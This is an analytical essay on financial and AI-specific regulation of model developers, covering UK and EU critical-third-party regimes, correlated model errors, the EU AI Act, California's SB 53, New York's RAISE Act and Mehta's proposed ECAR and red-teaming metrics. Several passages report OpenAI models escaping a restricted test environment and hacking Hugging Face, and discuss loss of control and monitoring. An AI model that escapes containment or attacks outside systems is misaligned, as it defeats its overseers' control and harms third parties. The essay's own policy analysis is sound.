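Britain's regime grew out of a 2021 warning from the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee that reliance on a few cloud and other critical providers could increase risks to financial stability. According to HM Treasury's *Approach to Designating Critical Third Parties* (2024), Parliament then gave the Treasury the power to designate suppliers and the financial regulators the power to set rules for them. The Treasury considers whether a disruption could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. Because this test has no 10% line, it leaves more room for judgement and perhaps for dispute.

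The first four designations took effect on 13 July 2026 and covered parts of Microsoft, Google Cloud, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. On 17 November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). BlackRock is better known as an asset manager, but it also sells investment software to other financial firms.

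In January 2026 the British Parliament's Treasury Committee said the Treasury must designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*. By early December the Treasury had designated cloud providers but no specialist AI developer.

British regulators can make binding rules for these suppliers, which gives them more direct power than their EU counterparts. The rules cover matters such as governance, supply chains and cyber security. Linklaters' *UK designates four tech firms as critical to financial system* (2026) notes that suppliers must also submit a self-assessment every year. The regulators are consulting on how to recover the cost of this oversight, with responses due by 19 January 2027, according to Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers*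 (2026). Suppliers may therefore have to share the cost of supervision, which is much easier to calculate than a contribution to systemic risk.

The companies' reaction was also very different from MetLife's. All nine either publicly supported the regime's aims or promised to cooperate. Press statements don't reliably reflect what companies say in private, but there are reasons to expect less resistance. The duties cover particular services rather than the whole company and don't require extra capital. The three biggest cloud providers also came under the regime on the same day, so none gained an advantage over the others. And cloud providers already have to convince banks that their services are reliable.

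In both regimes, banks and insurers remain responsible for managing the risks from their suppliers. A bank may not be able to do this fully for AI. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, a paper from a project that receives funding from Microsoft, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) point out that developers know their models' weaknesses but not how customers will use the models, while customers know the use but may not know the weaknesses. They would keep the customer primarily responsible, but also give duties to others according to their contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm. A regulator could assess knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm without measuring contribution.

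### Dependence on a product and danger from it

Both regimes measure how many financial firms depend on a supplier and how easily they could replace it. Like the G-SIB score, this measures how much damage a failure would do, not how likely one is. Regulators can check this dependence against contracts, which is a major advantage, but it is almost no guide to how dangerous the product is.

Suppose 40% of banks use one model to process insurance claims and loan applications, and switching to another would take them a year. That model's developer is a strong candidate for designation. Suppose a second model has no bank customers, but it enables a novice to break into a bank's network. It scores zero on every test in the table, even if an attack using it forces a bank to close. A measure of danger would have to start from what a model can do, which is closer to what the training-computation thresholds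 in AI laws are meant to capture.

Regulators know about the second danger, but they have mostly tried to reduce it by strengthening the defences of possible targets. In July 2026 the three EU authorities issued a statement on frontier models. According to ESMA's summary (2026), it set out measures to help financial firms prevent, detect and manage cyber risks linked to those models. Pinsent Masons reports that the authorities had also begun asking some designated suppliers how they handle these risks. This approach is sensible, since a bank needs good defences whoever built the attacker's tool, but it puts no duty on the tool's developer unless that developer is also a designated supplier.

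Even dependence is hard to see with AI. Wraight (2026), in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, reported that a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority found outside suppliers' AI in 53% of "high-materiality" systems at British financial firms. That shows heavy reliance on suppliers in general, but not how many of the systems use the same models. A fault in one model is a modest problem if the systems use twenty unrelated models, but it could be a very large one if nearly all of them use the same two.

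### When replacing the model doesn't remove the mistake

The EU's tests treat a supplier as less critical if its customers could switch to a competitor. That makes sense for an outage, provided the competitor is still running and can serve everyone, but less sense for errors, because the competitor's model may make the same ones.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked for such overlap among more than 350 models, using answers from two public leaderboards and a résumé-screening task. For each pair of models, they measured how often both picked the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On one leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question would match only a third of the time.

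This is better evidence of shared weakness than the correlated forecasts of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, because a multiple-choice question has several possible wrong answers. Models from the same company, or with the same architecture, tended to make more similar errors. But larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their companies and architectures differed, which makes a second supplier less useful to a bank as a backup.

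Random guessing is a low baseline, though. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so two students who had never met would also match more than a third of the time when both were wrong. Accurate models also have fewer errors in common because they make fewer errors. Suppose two weak models are both wrong on 30% of questions and agree on half of those, so they give the same wrong answer on 15% of all questions. Two strong models might both be wrong on 5% and agree on four fifths of those, or 4% of all questions. The strong models' errors are more alike, but a bank that checks one model against the other would still miss far fewer errors. The models in the study are also well behind today's, so the 60% figure may not hold for the ones banks now use.

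A little arithmetic shows why shared errors matter for a whole system. Suppose 100 banks each have yearly losses from AI errors with a standard deviation (a measure of how much they vary) of $10 million. The standard deviation of their combined losses is

$10 million × √(n + n(n − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of banks and ρ is the correlation between any two banks' losses. If the losses are independent, ρ is 0 and the result is $100 million. If ρ is 0.5, it is about $711 million. Now split the same business among 200 banks, each half the size. The independent figure falls to $71 million, but the correlated one barely moves, to $709 million. Spreading the business more widely hardly helps when the banks go wrong together.

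Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, develop this idea mathematically for AI agents that share an underlying model. They prove, within their framework, that the shared model sets a minimum for the system's expected shortfall, however many agents there are. Nagaraj and Lee, who both work in the Federal Reserve System, conclude that regulators should limit dependence on any single model in advance, because monitoring can't remove that minimum. DORA puts a widely used supplier under supervision but doesn't limit how many banks may use it.

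Their case against relying on monitoring is strongest for harm that nobody can undo, but it then assumes that no review can stop the harmful action. Some actions happen too fast to catch, but a bank that holds every large payment for an hour has a chance to stop a bad one. The numbers in their paper are illustrative, so they can't be used to estimate how high the floor is in practice. If models from different developers make similar errors, limiting each model's market share would lower the floor by less than one might hope.

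The European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors risks across the EU's financial system, received similar warnings from its scientific advisers in December 2025. *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, 2026) summarises that advice. It identifies five features of AI that could amplify a crisis: few providers (also a concern in Andrew Bailey's letter to the G20), uniform models, difficulty of monitoring, speed and excessive trust.

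The most urgent recommendation from Cecchetti and colleagues is to recalibrate banks' capital and liquidity requirements, for instance to allow for faster deposit runs and more frequent cyberattacks. Banks would bear the cost, even though part of the risk comes from AI developers. Regulating the banks is practical because developers are mostly outside the reach of financial regulators, and a bank with more capital can absorb a loss whatever caused it. But it gives developers little reason to make their models safer or less like their competitors' models. Cecchetti and colleagues accept that concentrated providers and uniform models may require fundamental changes beyond the existing rules for banks.

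### Harm outside the financial system

Designating OpenAI or Anthropic under either regime would leave most of the harm their models could do outside the regulators' reach. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) explicitly limits British oversight to the resilience of services to UK financial firms. Suppose a developer sells a model to most British banks, and a criminal uses the same model to shut down a hospital. If the banks' service continues without a fault, the developer may have met every duty its designation imposes.

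Some of the benefit spreads beyond the financial sector. If regulators make a cloud provider fix a weakness in a data centre that serves both banks and hospitals, the hospitals are safer too. The same could happen if an overseer made an AI developer protect its systems better against theft, since a stolen model can be used against anyone. But these benefits depend on banks sharing the weakness. If a model helps someone attack a water company, and no bank relies on the part that needs fixing, a financial regulator has no reason under these rules to ask for the fix.

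Governments could write similar rules for other sectors, and a health regulator could count the hospitals that depend on a model as the EU authorities count insurers. Such rules would cover more of the customers who suffer when a model stops working or gives bad answers, but not people harmed by someone else's use of the model, because those people don't appear in any register of contracts.

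## Laws that single out AI models and developers: the EU, California and New York

Some newer laws put duties on frontier developers because their models could harm anyone, including people who aren't customers. The European Union, California and New York decide which developers to cover partly by a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which legal duties apply. They measure this computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic operations a computer performs.

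A common estimate of the compute needed to train a language model is 6 × parameters × tokens, where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and tokens are the word fragments it trains on. A model with 200 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens therefore takes about 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. An inspector can check a developer's figure against its hardware. For example, 16,000 chips that each perform 400 trillion useful operations a second will perform about 3.3 × 10^25 operations in 60 days. A regulator can therefore measure training compute, much as it can measure a chemical plant's discharge, although compute is a far less direct measure of harm.

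### How a model comes to have "systemic risk" in the EU

The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models, which can do many tasks, and puts its heaviest duties on those "with systemic risk". Hacker and colleagues break the legal definition into three parts. The risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, through the model's reach or through harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. And it must be able to spread widely through the products that other companies build on the model.

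That definition is hard to apply to a model that is still in training, so the Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities unless its provider, the company that puts it on the market, shows otherwise. The European Commission's *Article 52* page gives the procedure. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. It can argue at the same time that its model is an exception. If the Commission finds the argument too weak, the model keeps its classification.

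*European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that a provider arguing that its model poses no systemic risk has to base the argument on the model's capabilities. Hacker and colleagues read the EU AI Act more generously and think a very capable model with near-perfect safeguards might not pose a systemic risk. The Commission's approach seems safer, because someone who steals a model can often remove its safeguards.

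The Commission can also designate a model below the line, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. Annex XIII of the Act lists what it must consider:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the training compute, or stand-ins such as cost and energy use
- the kinds of input and output the model handles
- its results on tests of capability, including its autonomy and the tools it can use
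- its reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users
- its number of registered end users

These criteria have no set weights, and neither do the ten factors that American regulators consider before designating a financial company. A provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

In MetLife's case, the regulators had to explain why the company could endanger the financial system. For models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, the EU instead puts the burden on the provider to show that its model does not pose systemic risk. Below that threshold, the Commission has to justify the designation itself, so a designated provider could raise objections much like MetLife's.

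### The provider's duties

Article 55 of the Act requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its infrastructure against attack. A voluntary code of practice published in July 2025 gives the details. A provider that signs and follows the code is presumed to comply with the parts of the Act the code covers.

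The code names four risks that signatories must always examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, the code also requires outside evaluators. A provider can do without them if its model is similar to one already considered safe enough, or if it can't find qualified experts. The deadline for reporting an incident ranges from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for damage to property.

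These duties are the same for a model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP as for one trained with 2 × 10^27. The more dangerous model probably needs more testing and more fixes, but the provider decides much of this for itself. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’*, points out that providers choose what counts as safe, which evaluation is conclusive and when to stop testing, and that nobody requires them to disclose that these were their own decisions. Two providers could therefore both comply while taking very different risks.

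### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission's AI Office could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, test models and order corrections. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that it can also restrict a model's availability and fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. According to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*, an amending law postponed the Act's requirements for most high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 but did not delay the new powers over general-purpose models.

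The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* notes that providers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions about Article 55. More than 30 providers reportedly received a request, but the Commission did not publish their names in full, according to 虎嗅网's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site. The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk. As of early December, the Commission does not appear to have published one or announced any designation, successful rebuttal or fine.

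In July, before the EU's enforcement powers began, OpenAI models escaped a restricted test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, reports that Brando Benifei, who had steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of this from a company blog post. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, explains that the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, which made it unclear how the Act could be enforced in this case. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that OpenAI did have to report this incident but that developers may not have to report future ones.

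The Commission has since taken a firmer tone. On 11 September its spokesman said that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In November it asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed.

The EU has limited capacity to check providers' answers. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter in which civil society groups, researchers and members of the European Parliament warn that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about compute and test results.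 Compute is easier to check because there are invoices for chips and electricity.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 (signed in September 2025) and New York's RAISE Act (signed that December and later amended) are narrower than the EU's law and much more similar to each other than to it. Both require large developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and to report serious incidents.

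| | EU AI Act and code | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | August 2025, enforced from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Compute threshold | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
| Yearly revenue needed for full duties | None | $500 million | $500 million |
| Models below the compute threshold | Commission can designate them | Not covered | Not covered |
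| Deadline for reporting incidents | 2 to 15 days, by type of harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Outside evaluation | Required by the code, with exceptions | Optional | Optional |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

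Illinois's SB 315, approved in 2026, has much the same structure as California's law and the same reporting deadlines. The main difference is that it requires an independent audit, a requirement California and New York both considered and dropped. According to CSIS, the Illinois and California laws also protect whistleblowers, while the final RAISE Act does not.

The American penalties are tiny for the largest companies. A developer with €20 billion in yearly turnover could face an EU fine of €600 million, while an American fine of $1 million equals roughly half an hour of its turnover. SB 53 allows a fine if a developer breaks its own published framework, which gives the framework legal force but also gives the developer a reason to promise little in it.

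California defines a catastrophic risk as one where the developer's model would "materially contribute" to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. This is the closest any of these laws comes to dividing responsibility among developers, but the test is only whether a contribution is material. If an attacker used models from three developers and each model did an essential part of the work, all three would have contributed materially, and nobody would have to decide how large each share was.

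### One developer under each law

Take an invented developer whose first model is the one above, at 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. Its second has 500 billion parameters and trains on 40 trillion tokens, which takes 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. It sells both in Europe and the United States. Once New York's law is in force, its position is:

| | First model | Second model | Second model, a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute, FLOP | 2.4 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^26 | 1.2 × 10^26 |
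| Revenue in the previous year | $200 million | $400 million | $600 million |
| EU duties for systemic risk | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Full duties in California and New York | No | No | Yes |

In the middle column, California already requires the developer to do things such as report on each new model and give notice of serious incidents, but only companies above the revenue threshold can be fined. A year later, the developer also has to publish a safety framework because its sales have risen, even though the model is no more dangerous.

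If the developer keeps its second model to itself, the EU's duties might not apply, because they begin when a company places a model on the market. The European Commission's *General FAQ* interprets that phrase to include internal use that is essential to a product or service for others, but a model that only helps with research might not be covered. California's rule is better here because it requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models.

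Suppose a competitor uses 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train a smaller model on a larger model's answers, and the smaller model gains most of the larger one's skill at hacking. The Commission could designate the smaller model, but California and New York could do nothing under these laws, however dangerous the model turned out to be. An early version of SB 53 would have let California's attorney general ask the legislature to cover smaller developers, but the final version does not include that provision.

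Each of these laws imposes the same basic duties on every developer above its threshold, whereas the bank surcharge rises with a bank's score. None of them involves estimating a developer's share of a joint risk. The invented developer needs to know its own compute and revenue, but nothing about other developers' models. As with the chemical plants, though, nothing caps the total risk if more developers enter the market.

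The number of models above each threshold is also unclear. CSIS, using May 2026 estimates by the research group Epoch AI, counts three above 10^26 FLOP and about fifteen more above 10^25. *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026) cites an earlier Epoch estimate of at least 30 above 10^25 by June 2025. Companies rarely publish how much compute they use for training, so both counts probably miss some models. CSIS infers that California's law covers only OpenAI and xAI, but Anthropic has also published a compliance framework under it. Sexton also cites a projection of 239 models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030. If that is roughly right, ordinary models will soon exceed the American threshold, and the revenue test will be the main limit on who is covered.

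### One model's capabilities or the links between many

Hacker and colleagues argue that the EU has misunderstood systemic risk. The AI Act ties it to the capabilities of a single advanced model, whereas finance researchers look for it in the interactions between firms.

The requirement that a risk be "specific" to high-impact capabilities has odd results. Hacker and colleagues think the prevailing reading is that a risk counts as systemic only if it is significantly greater with the most advanced models than with older ones. Suppose an older model lets a novice succeed in 10% of attempted break-ins and the newest raises that to 11%. The extra risk is small, so it may not qualify. If the figures were 1% and 5%, it probably would, even though the newest model would be less than half as dangerous as in the first case. When a better model comes out, last year's may also no longer be among the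 most advanced, although it is just as dangerous as before and may have more users.

A related EU law, the Digital Services Act, uses reach instead, putting extra duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Commission has designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine under this law. Reach better reflects the risk of one fault affecting many people at once. But the law regulates the service, not how a developer trains the model behind it, and a reach threshold would miss a powerful hacking model with 500 customers.

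The best reply to Hacker and colleagues is that a duty has to concern something its holder can control. A developer can test its own model for hacking skill before release, but it can't inspect its competitors' models or know which of them a bank will install next year. Banking regulators accepted a similar limit, since the American surcharge is also based on one bank's failure at a time. The score used to set the surcharge does include a bank's lending to other financial firms, while the only comparable measure in the AI Act is the number of users.

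Hacker and colleagues agree that a legislature may limit duties to certain models for practical reasons, such as sparing small companies or having a clear rule. They object to writing that limit into the definition of systemic risk, because that implies less advanced models can't create any. They are right about the definition, but correcting it would change fairly little for the largest developers, who would still have to run the same tests.

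The more serious gap is that nobody has a duty to look for correlated failures. If five developers' models all overlook the same kind of malicious instruction, each developer could comply by reasonably evaluating its own model, and nobody would have to find out that the weakness is shared. The code lists "compounding effects" among the features that can make a risk systemic, but each provider still assesses its own model. The AI Office is better placed to look for shared weaknesses because it can request test results from dozens of providers and compare them. That would take more than 36 people, but it would not require changing the definition.

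### Regulating companies instead of models

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose imposing duties on a company based on what kind of company it is. Their illustrative threshold would cover any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of advanced general AI.

Part of their case is that training compute is becoming a worse guide to capability. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which did better on hard problems when given more time to think. A small version, o1-mini, outperformed many larger models at mathematics and coding, although its training almost certainly used less than 10^26 FLOP. Compute is also hard to define, because a law has to specify whether the total includes failed training runs or the computation used to generate artificial training data. If a model keeps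 learning while customers use it, the law may have to count that computation too. Developers could use any of these ambiguities to stay just under the threshold.

SB 53 partly addresses this by counting later rounds of training toward a model's total compute. It doesn't count the compute a model uses to reason through users' requests, so the o1 problem remains.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also consider basing duties directly on dangerous capabilities, but reject this for now. Experts disagree about how to measure these capabilities, and a developer that would face new duties on finding one has a reason not to look. This last objection is serious, and compute thresholds avoid it because they apply whether or not a developer looks for dangerous capabilities.

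Ball and Ramakrishnan's strongest argument is that many risks don't belong to any one model. A developer might fail to stop a spy from stealing the method behind its next system, or an employee from sabotaging its safety checks. Two models could also be dangerous in combination, such as a highly capable agent with no knowledge of dangerous biology and a weak model that has that knowledge. They compare AI developers with banks, where a lapse in the firm's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight, which rarely happens to a drug that has already shipped. Under company-wide rules, a developer could report on its activities at regular intervals, and nobody would have to decide whether an update counts as a new model.

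A company that spends $2.4 billion could try to evade a spending threshold by dividing the money among three subsidiaries at $800 million each. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat companies under common control as one, and that this would be obvious with only five to ten American firms at the frontier. That seems right for American companies, but it would be much harder to audit the research budget of a foreign developer that puts its model online for anyone to download.

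They are more worried that the rule would cover too few companies. If dangerous capabilities spread to cheap models, a threshold based on spending will miss developers who copy frontier models at a fraction of the cost. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they don't have a very good answer for those models, and suggest investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure. The EU can partly address the problem by using its power to designate smaller models, provided the AI Office finds out about them in time.

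A spending test is also hard to define, because someone must decide which salaries, chips and experiments count as work on advanced AI. It measures a company's spending rather than the danger its models pose, so a developer could cross the threshold by spending an extra $200 million on security if the law counted that as research.

A law can combine regulation of models with regulation of companies, because the event that triggers a duty can differ from what the duty covers. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a hybrid in which training one large model brings the whole company under the rules. SB 53, which California adopted less than three months after their paper, is close to that hybrid. It combines a compute threshold with a revenue test, and its duties extend to how the company governs itself and uses its models internally. This approach handles stolen secrets and internal use better than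 rules about individual models do. However, SB 53 still treats a developer with $600 million in revenue much like one with $60 billion, which some proposals for graduated duties would change.

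## Proposals to designate systemically important AI companies

In 2026 several people proposed regulating the most important AI companies the way bank regulators treat G-SIBs. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, gives the most detailed version. ("Macro-prudential" rules aim to protect a whole system, whereas ordinary prudential rules aim to keep one firm sound.)

Mehta would create a tier of "Systemically Important AI Institutions" for laboratories whose failure or compromise would be serious for the whole AI industry because of their capabilities, concentration of computing power or links to other companies' products. Requirements would rise with a laboratory's overall footprint. But the paper sets no numerical test for inclusion, so a regulator would have to argue each case, and a laboratory could object on many of the same grounds as MetLife. Mehta wants courts to be able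 to review the decision.

The numbers in the proposal apply to individual models, and for now only to those that developers use for their own research, testing and production. Mehta starts with internal use because developers often use their most capable models internally before releasing them, and because few rules cover that use.

### Scoring one model

The main metric, Effective Compute-at-Risk (ECAR), is meant to show how much damage a model could do if it pursued goals its developers did not intend:

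ECAR = training compute × autonomy × reach

Autonomy and reach run from 0 to 1. An autonomy of 1 means the model can act as freely as the most autonomous system in the industry so far. A reach of 1 means it could affect as many users and other systems as the most widely deployed model.

Mehta's example is a research agent inside a designated laboratory, trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP. It has many tools and a lasting memory but can't deploy code by itself, so its autonomy is 0.70. Only about 400 researchers use it, but it writes to a software pipeline that feeds the company's production systems, so its reach is 0.15. The score is 3 × 10^26 × 0.70 × 0.15 = 3.15 × 10^25.

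The strictest requirements start at 5 × 10^25, a threshold Mehta describes as illustrative, so on these figures the model would not face them. But the evaluator isn't sure of either factor. Autonomy could be anywhere from 0.55 to 0.85, and reach from 0.10 to 0.25. Mehta uses the top of each range so that a laboratory that reveals little is treated more strictly. The score becomes 3 × 10^26 × 0.85 × 0.25, or about 6.4 × 10^25, which puts the model in the top tier.

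A model in that tier also needs 1,000 "Cumulative Red-Team Hours". Red-teaming means attacking a model on purpose to find its weaknesses, and the metric counts an hour for less if the tester is not independent or has limited access to the model:

| Testers | Hours | Weight for independence | Weight for access | Hours that count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory's own team | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
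| Outside contractors | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
| National AI safety institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
| Total | 1,680 | | | 588 |

The laboratory is 412 hours short. Its own team would need about 1,370 more hours to make up the difference. The safety institute would need 1,030 at its present level of access, but only 412 if it could examine the model's internals. The formula therefore gives the laboratory a good reason to grant independent testers more access. But it still measures effort, so 400 hours of testing count the same whether they find nothing or expose a serious flaw.

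The last metric, the Alignment Robustness Score, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how consistently a model behaves safely under attack and in long or unfamiliar tasks. The research agent scores 0.62, below the required 0.75. Because it fails on all three metrics, the agent is disconnected from the pipeline until an independent audit. The laboratory also has to restrict the agent's network access, stop adding users or tools, and arrange an independent evaluation.

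### How much depends on the uncertain factors

Here is the agent's score, in units of 10^25, for each combination of the low, middle and high values:

| | Reach 0.10 | Reach 0.15 | Reach 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy 0.55 | 1.65 | 2.48 | 4.13 |
| Autonomy 0.70 | 2.10 | 3.15 | 5.25 |
| Autonomy 0.85 | 2.55 | 3.83 | 6.38 |

Only two of the nine combinations score above 5, and both use the highest value for reach. The cautious score would still be 5.25 if the laboratory disclosed everything about the agent's tools and the evaluator settled on an autonomy of 0.70, so Mehta isn't quite right that partial disclosure pushes the laboratory into the top tier. The placement results from uncertainty about reach, which even an honest laboratory may struggle to reduce because reach depends on what other teams later connect to the agent.

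A score can also fall because a competitor grows. If the industry's most widely deployed model doubled its reach, the agent's reach would halve on this scale. Its cautious score would be about 3.2 × 10^25, well below the top tier. Method 1 of the bank surcharge has a similar weakness, which method 2 avoids by using fixed coefficients.

Small models are very unlikely to get a high ECAR score, because autonomy and reach are never more than 1, so the score is never more than the training compute. Even if a model trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP on a larger model's answers were the most autonomous and most widely used in the world, it would score less than a tenth of the top-tier threshold. Mehta specifies "effective" compute, which might include an adjustment for better training methods, but the paper gives no formula for one.

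The OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face in July are a useful test because their reach would have been close to zero until they escaped. Mehta anticipates such cases and proposes a small minimum value of reach for very capable models. But a confined model with the research agent's compute and autonomy would be in the top tier only if that minimum were at least about 0.24, which is not a small value.

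ECAR estimates the damage one model could do, much as the G-SIB score does for one bank. It doesn't estimate a model's marginal contribution to the industry's risk, so two agents get the same scores whether or not they share a weakness. Mehta proposes a separate way to deal with shared weaknesses, a government clearinghouse that would collect reports of dangerous capabilities and security failures. If the same type of jailbreak (a way of getting round a model's safeguards) worked on two laboratories' models within one reporting period, the clearinghouse would treat it as a warning about the whole industry. It would also track shared training data, cloud providers and testing tools. The clearinghouse seems to me the most valuable part of the proposal, because the EU's rules don't require anyone to look for correlated failures. Mehta concedes that the necessary measurements don't exist yet,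 and that banking took decades to build the reporting its own measurements rely on.

### Stricter rules when progress speeds up

Bank regulators can raise capital requirements while credit is booming and lower them in a downturn. The extra requirement, called the countercyclical buffer, is normally at most 2.5% of risk-weighted assets. Regulators start from the credit-to-GDP gap, which is how far a country's ratio of debt to national output has risen above its long-run trend, but they make the final decision themselves.

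Mehta's equivalent is a "Capability Surge Index", based on how fast the combined ECAR of the designated laboratories has risen over a period of weeks to a few quarters. The index would also take into account results on standard tests of AI agents and whether any model had crossed a danger threshold announced in advance. If a model crossed such a threshold, controls could tighten without waiting for the index. Otherwise the regulator would look at the index, decide how strict to be and explain the decision publicly.

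Tightening the buffer when progress is fast makes sense because competing developers are probably most tempted to skip testing then. Tightening it for every designated laboratory at once would slow them all without favouring any of them.

However, the index might miss a surge because it measures autonomy and reach relative to the leading systems. If every laboratory's models became twice as autonomous and reached twice as many users in one quarter, with no more compute, the combined ECAR wouldn't change. The regulator would have to rely on the test results and danger thresholds, which Mehta treats as supplements but which should probably be the main inputs.

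I also find the case for loosening the rules in slow periods weaker for AI than for banking. Regulators release bank capital in a downturn so that banks can absorb losses and keep lending, but existing models don't become safer when progress slows. Mehta's argument is partly political, since rules that visibly relax may be more likely to survive a change of government. That is a fair concern after FSOC's reversals, but it doesn't affect how dangerous the models are.

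### Where the comparison with banks breaks down

Mehta acknowledges that the analogy has limits. A bank's assets must equal its debts plus its equity, so an auditor can check the figures against one another, but AI capability has no such identity. Investors and lenders continuously reprice a bank's risk, but no market prices the danger of a laboratory's models, so measures like SRISK would lack the data they need. AI capabilities change within weeks or quarters, while credit cycles last years, so supervisors have less time to form a judgement. In a financial panic a central bank can lend freely, but no institution could reverse the spread of an AI system that had escaped control.

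A capital buffer also differs from a red-teaming "buffer" because capital absorbs losses after something goes wrong. An extra 412 hours of red-teaming might prevent a disaster but would not pay for one. Nobody has a curve for red-team hours like the Federal Reserve's for capital, so the 1,000-hour threshold could be far too low or a waste of effort.

Mehta also raises a harsher objection. The metrics are estimates based on other estimates, the technology may change too fast for bank-style supervision, and the agency that would run the system currently has little interest in enforcement. The system could therefore look rigorous while giving false assurance. Mehta replies that the proposal borrows the function of the bank rules without copying their form, and that the metrics are a starting point for regulators to calibrate, and possibly reject, in a pilot.

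That reply would be more convincing if the pilot tested the metrics. Mehta proposes exercises in which one team simulates an incident, such as an employee stealing a model, and another responds. The exercises would measure how quickly people sort the reports, how long the intruder stays inside, whether anyone adopts the fixes, and how good the disclosures are. These measures would help evaluate the clearinghouse, but it could do well on all of them even if ECAR had no relation to damage. Economists checked MES and SRISK against what happened to banks in 2008. The nearest equivalent would be to score models as they were before real incidents and see whether those with higher scores did more harm, although there have been few incidents to study.

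The pilot would also have to be voluntary. Mehta suggests that the Bureau of Industry and Security, the American export-control agency, receive the reports and that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluate the models, but neither can require developers to report incidents. A government could also use a channel built for safety reports to spy on developers' capabilities or punish companies it disliked. To limit this risk, Mehta would restrict what officials may do with the data, keep model parameters and user data out of the reports, and make the system expire unless legislators renewed it.

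### Five percent of the world's computing power

Greg Jensen, who manages investments at the hedge fund Bridgewater, has suggested a much simpler test. In a September 2026 interview listed on Bridgewater's *Greg Jensen* page, he argued for regulating the largest holders of AI computing power like systemically important banks. The threshold would be about 5% of American or global capacity. 杨宸 (2026) reported on the Chinese business site Wallstreetcn that Jensen also called a limit on how much computing power one company may hold acceptable, and compared it to the limits on traders' positions in some financial markets. According to HedgeCo.Net's *Bridgewater Pitched Policymakers on an AI “Token Tax”* (2026), the firm also wants regulators to interview laboratory staff regularly about safety risks in new models.

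A regulator could count chips more easily than it could score autonomy, and at most 20 companies could each hold 5% of the global total. But the law would have to define who "controls" a chip that a cloud provider owns and an AI developer rents. Counting only owners would exempt a developer that rents all its chips, while counting only users would exempt a cloud provider whose data centres serve half the industry.

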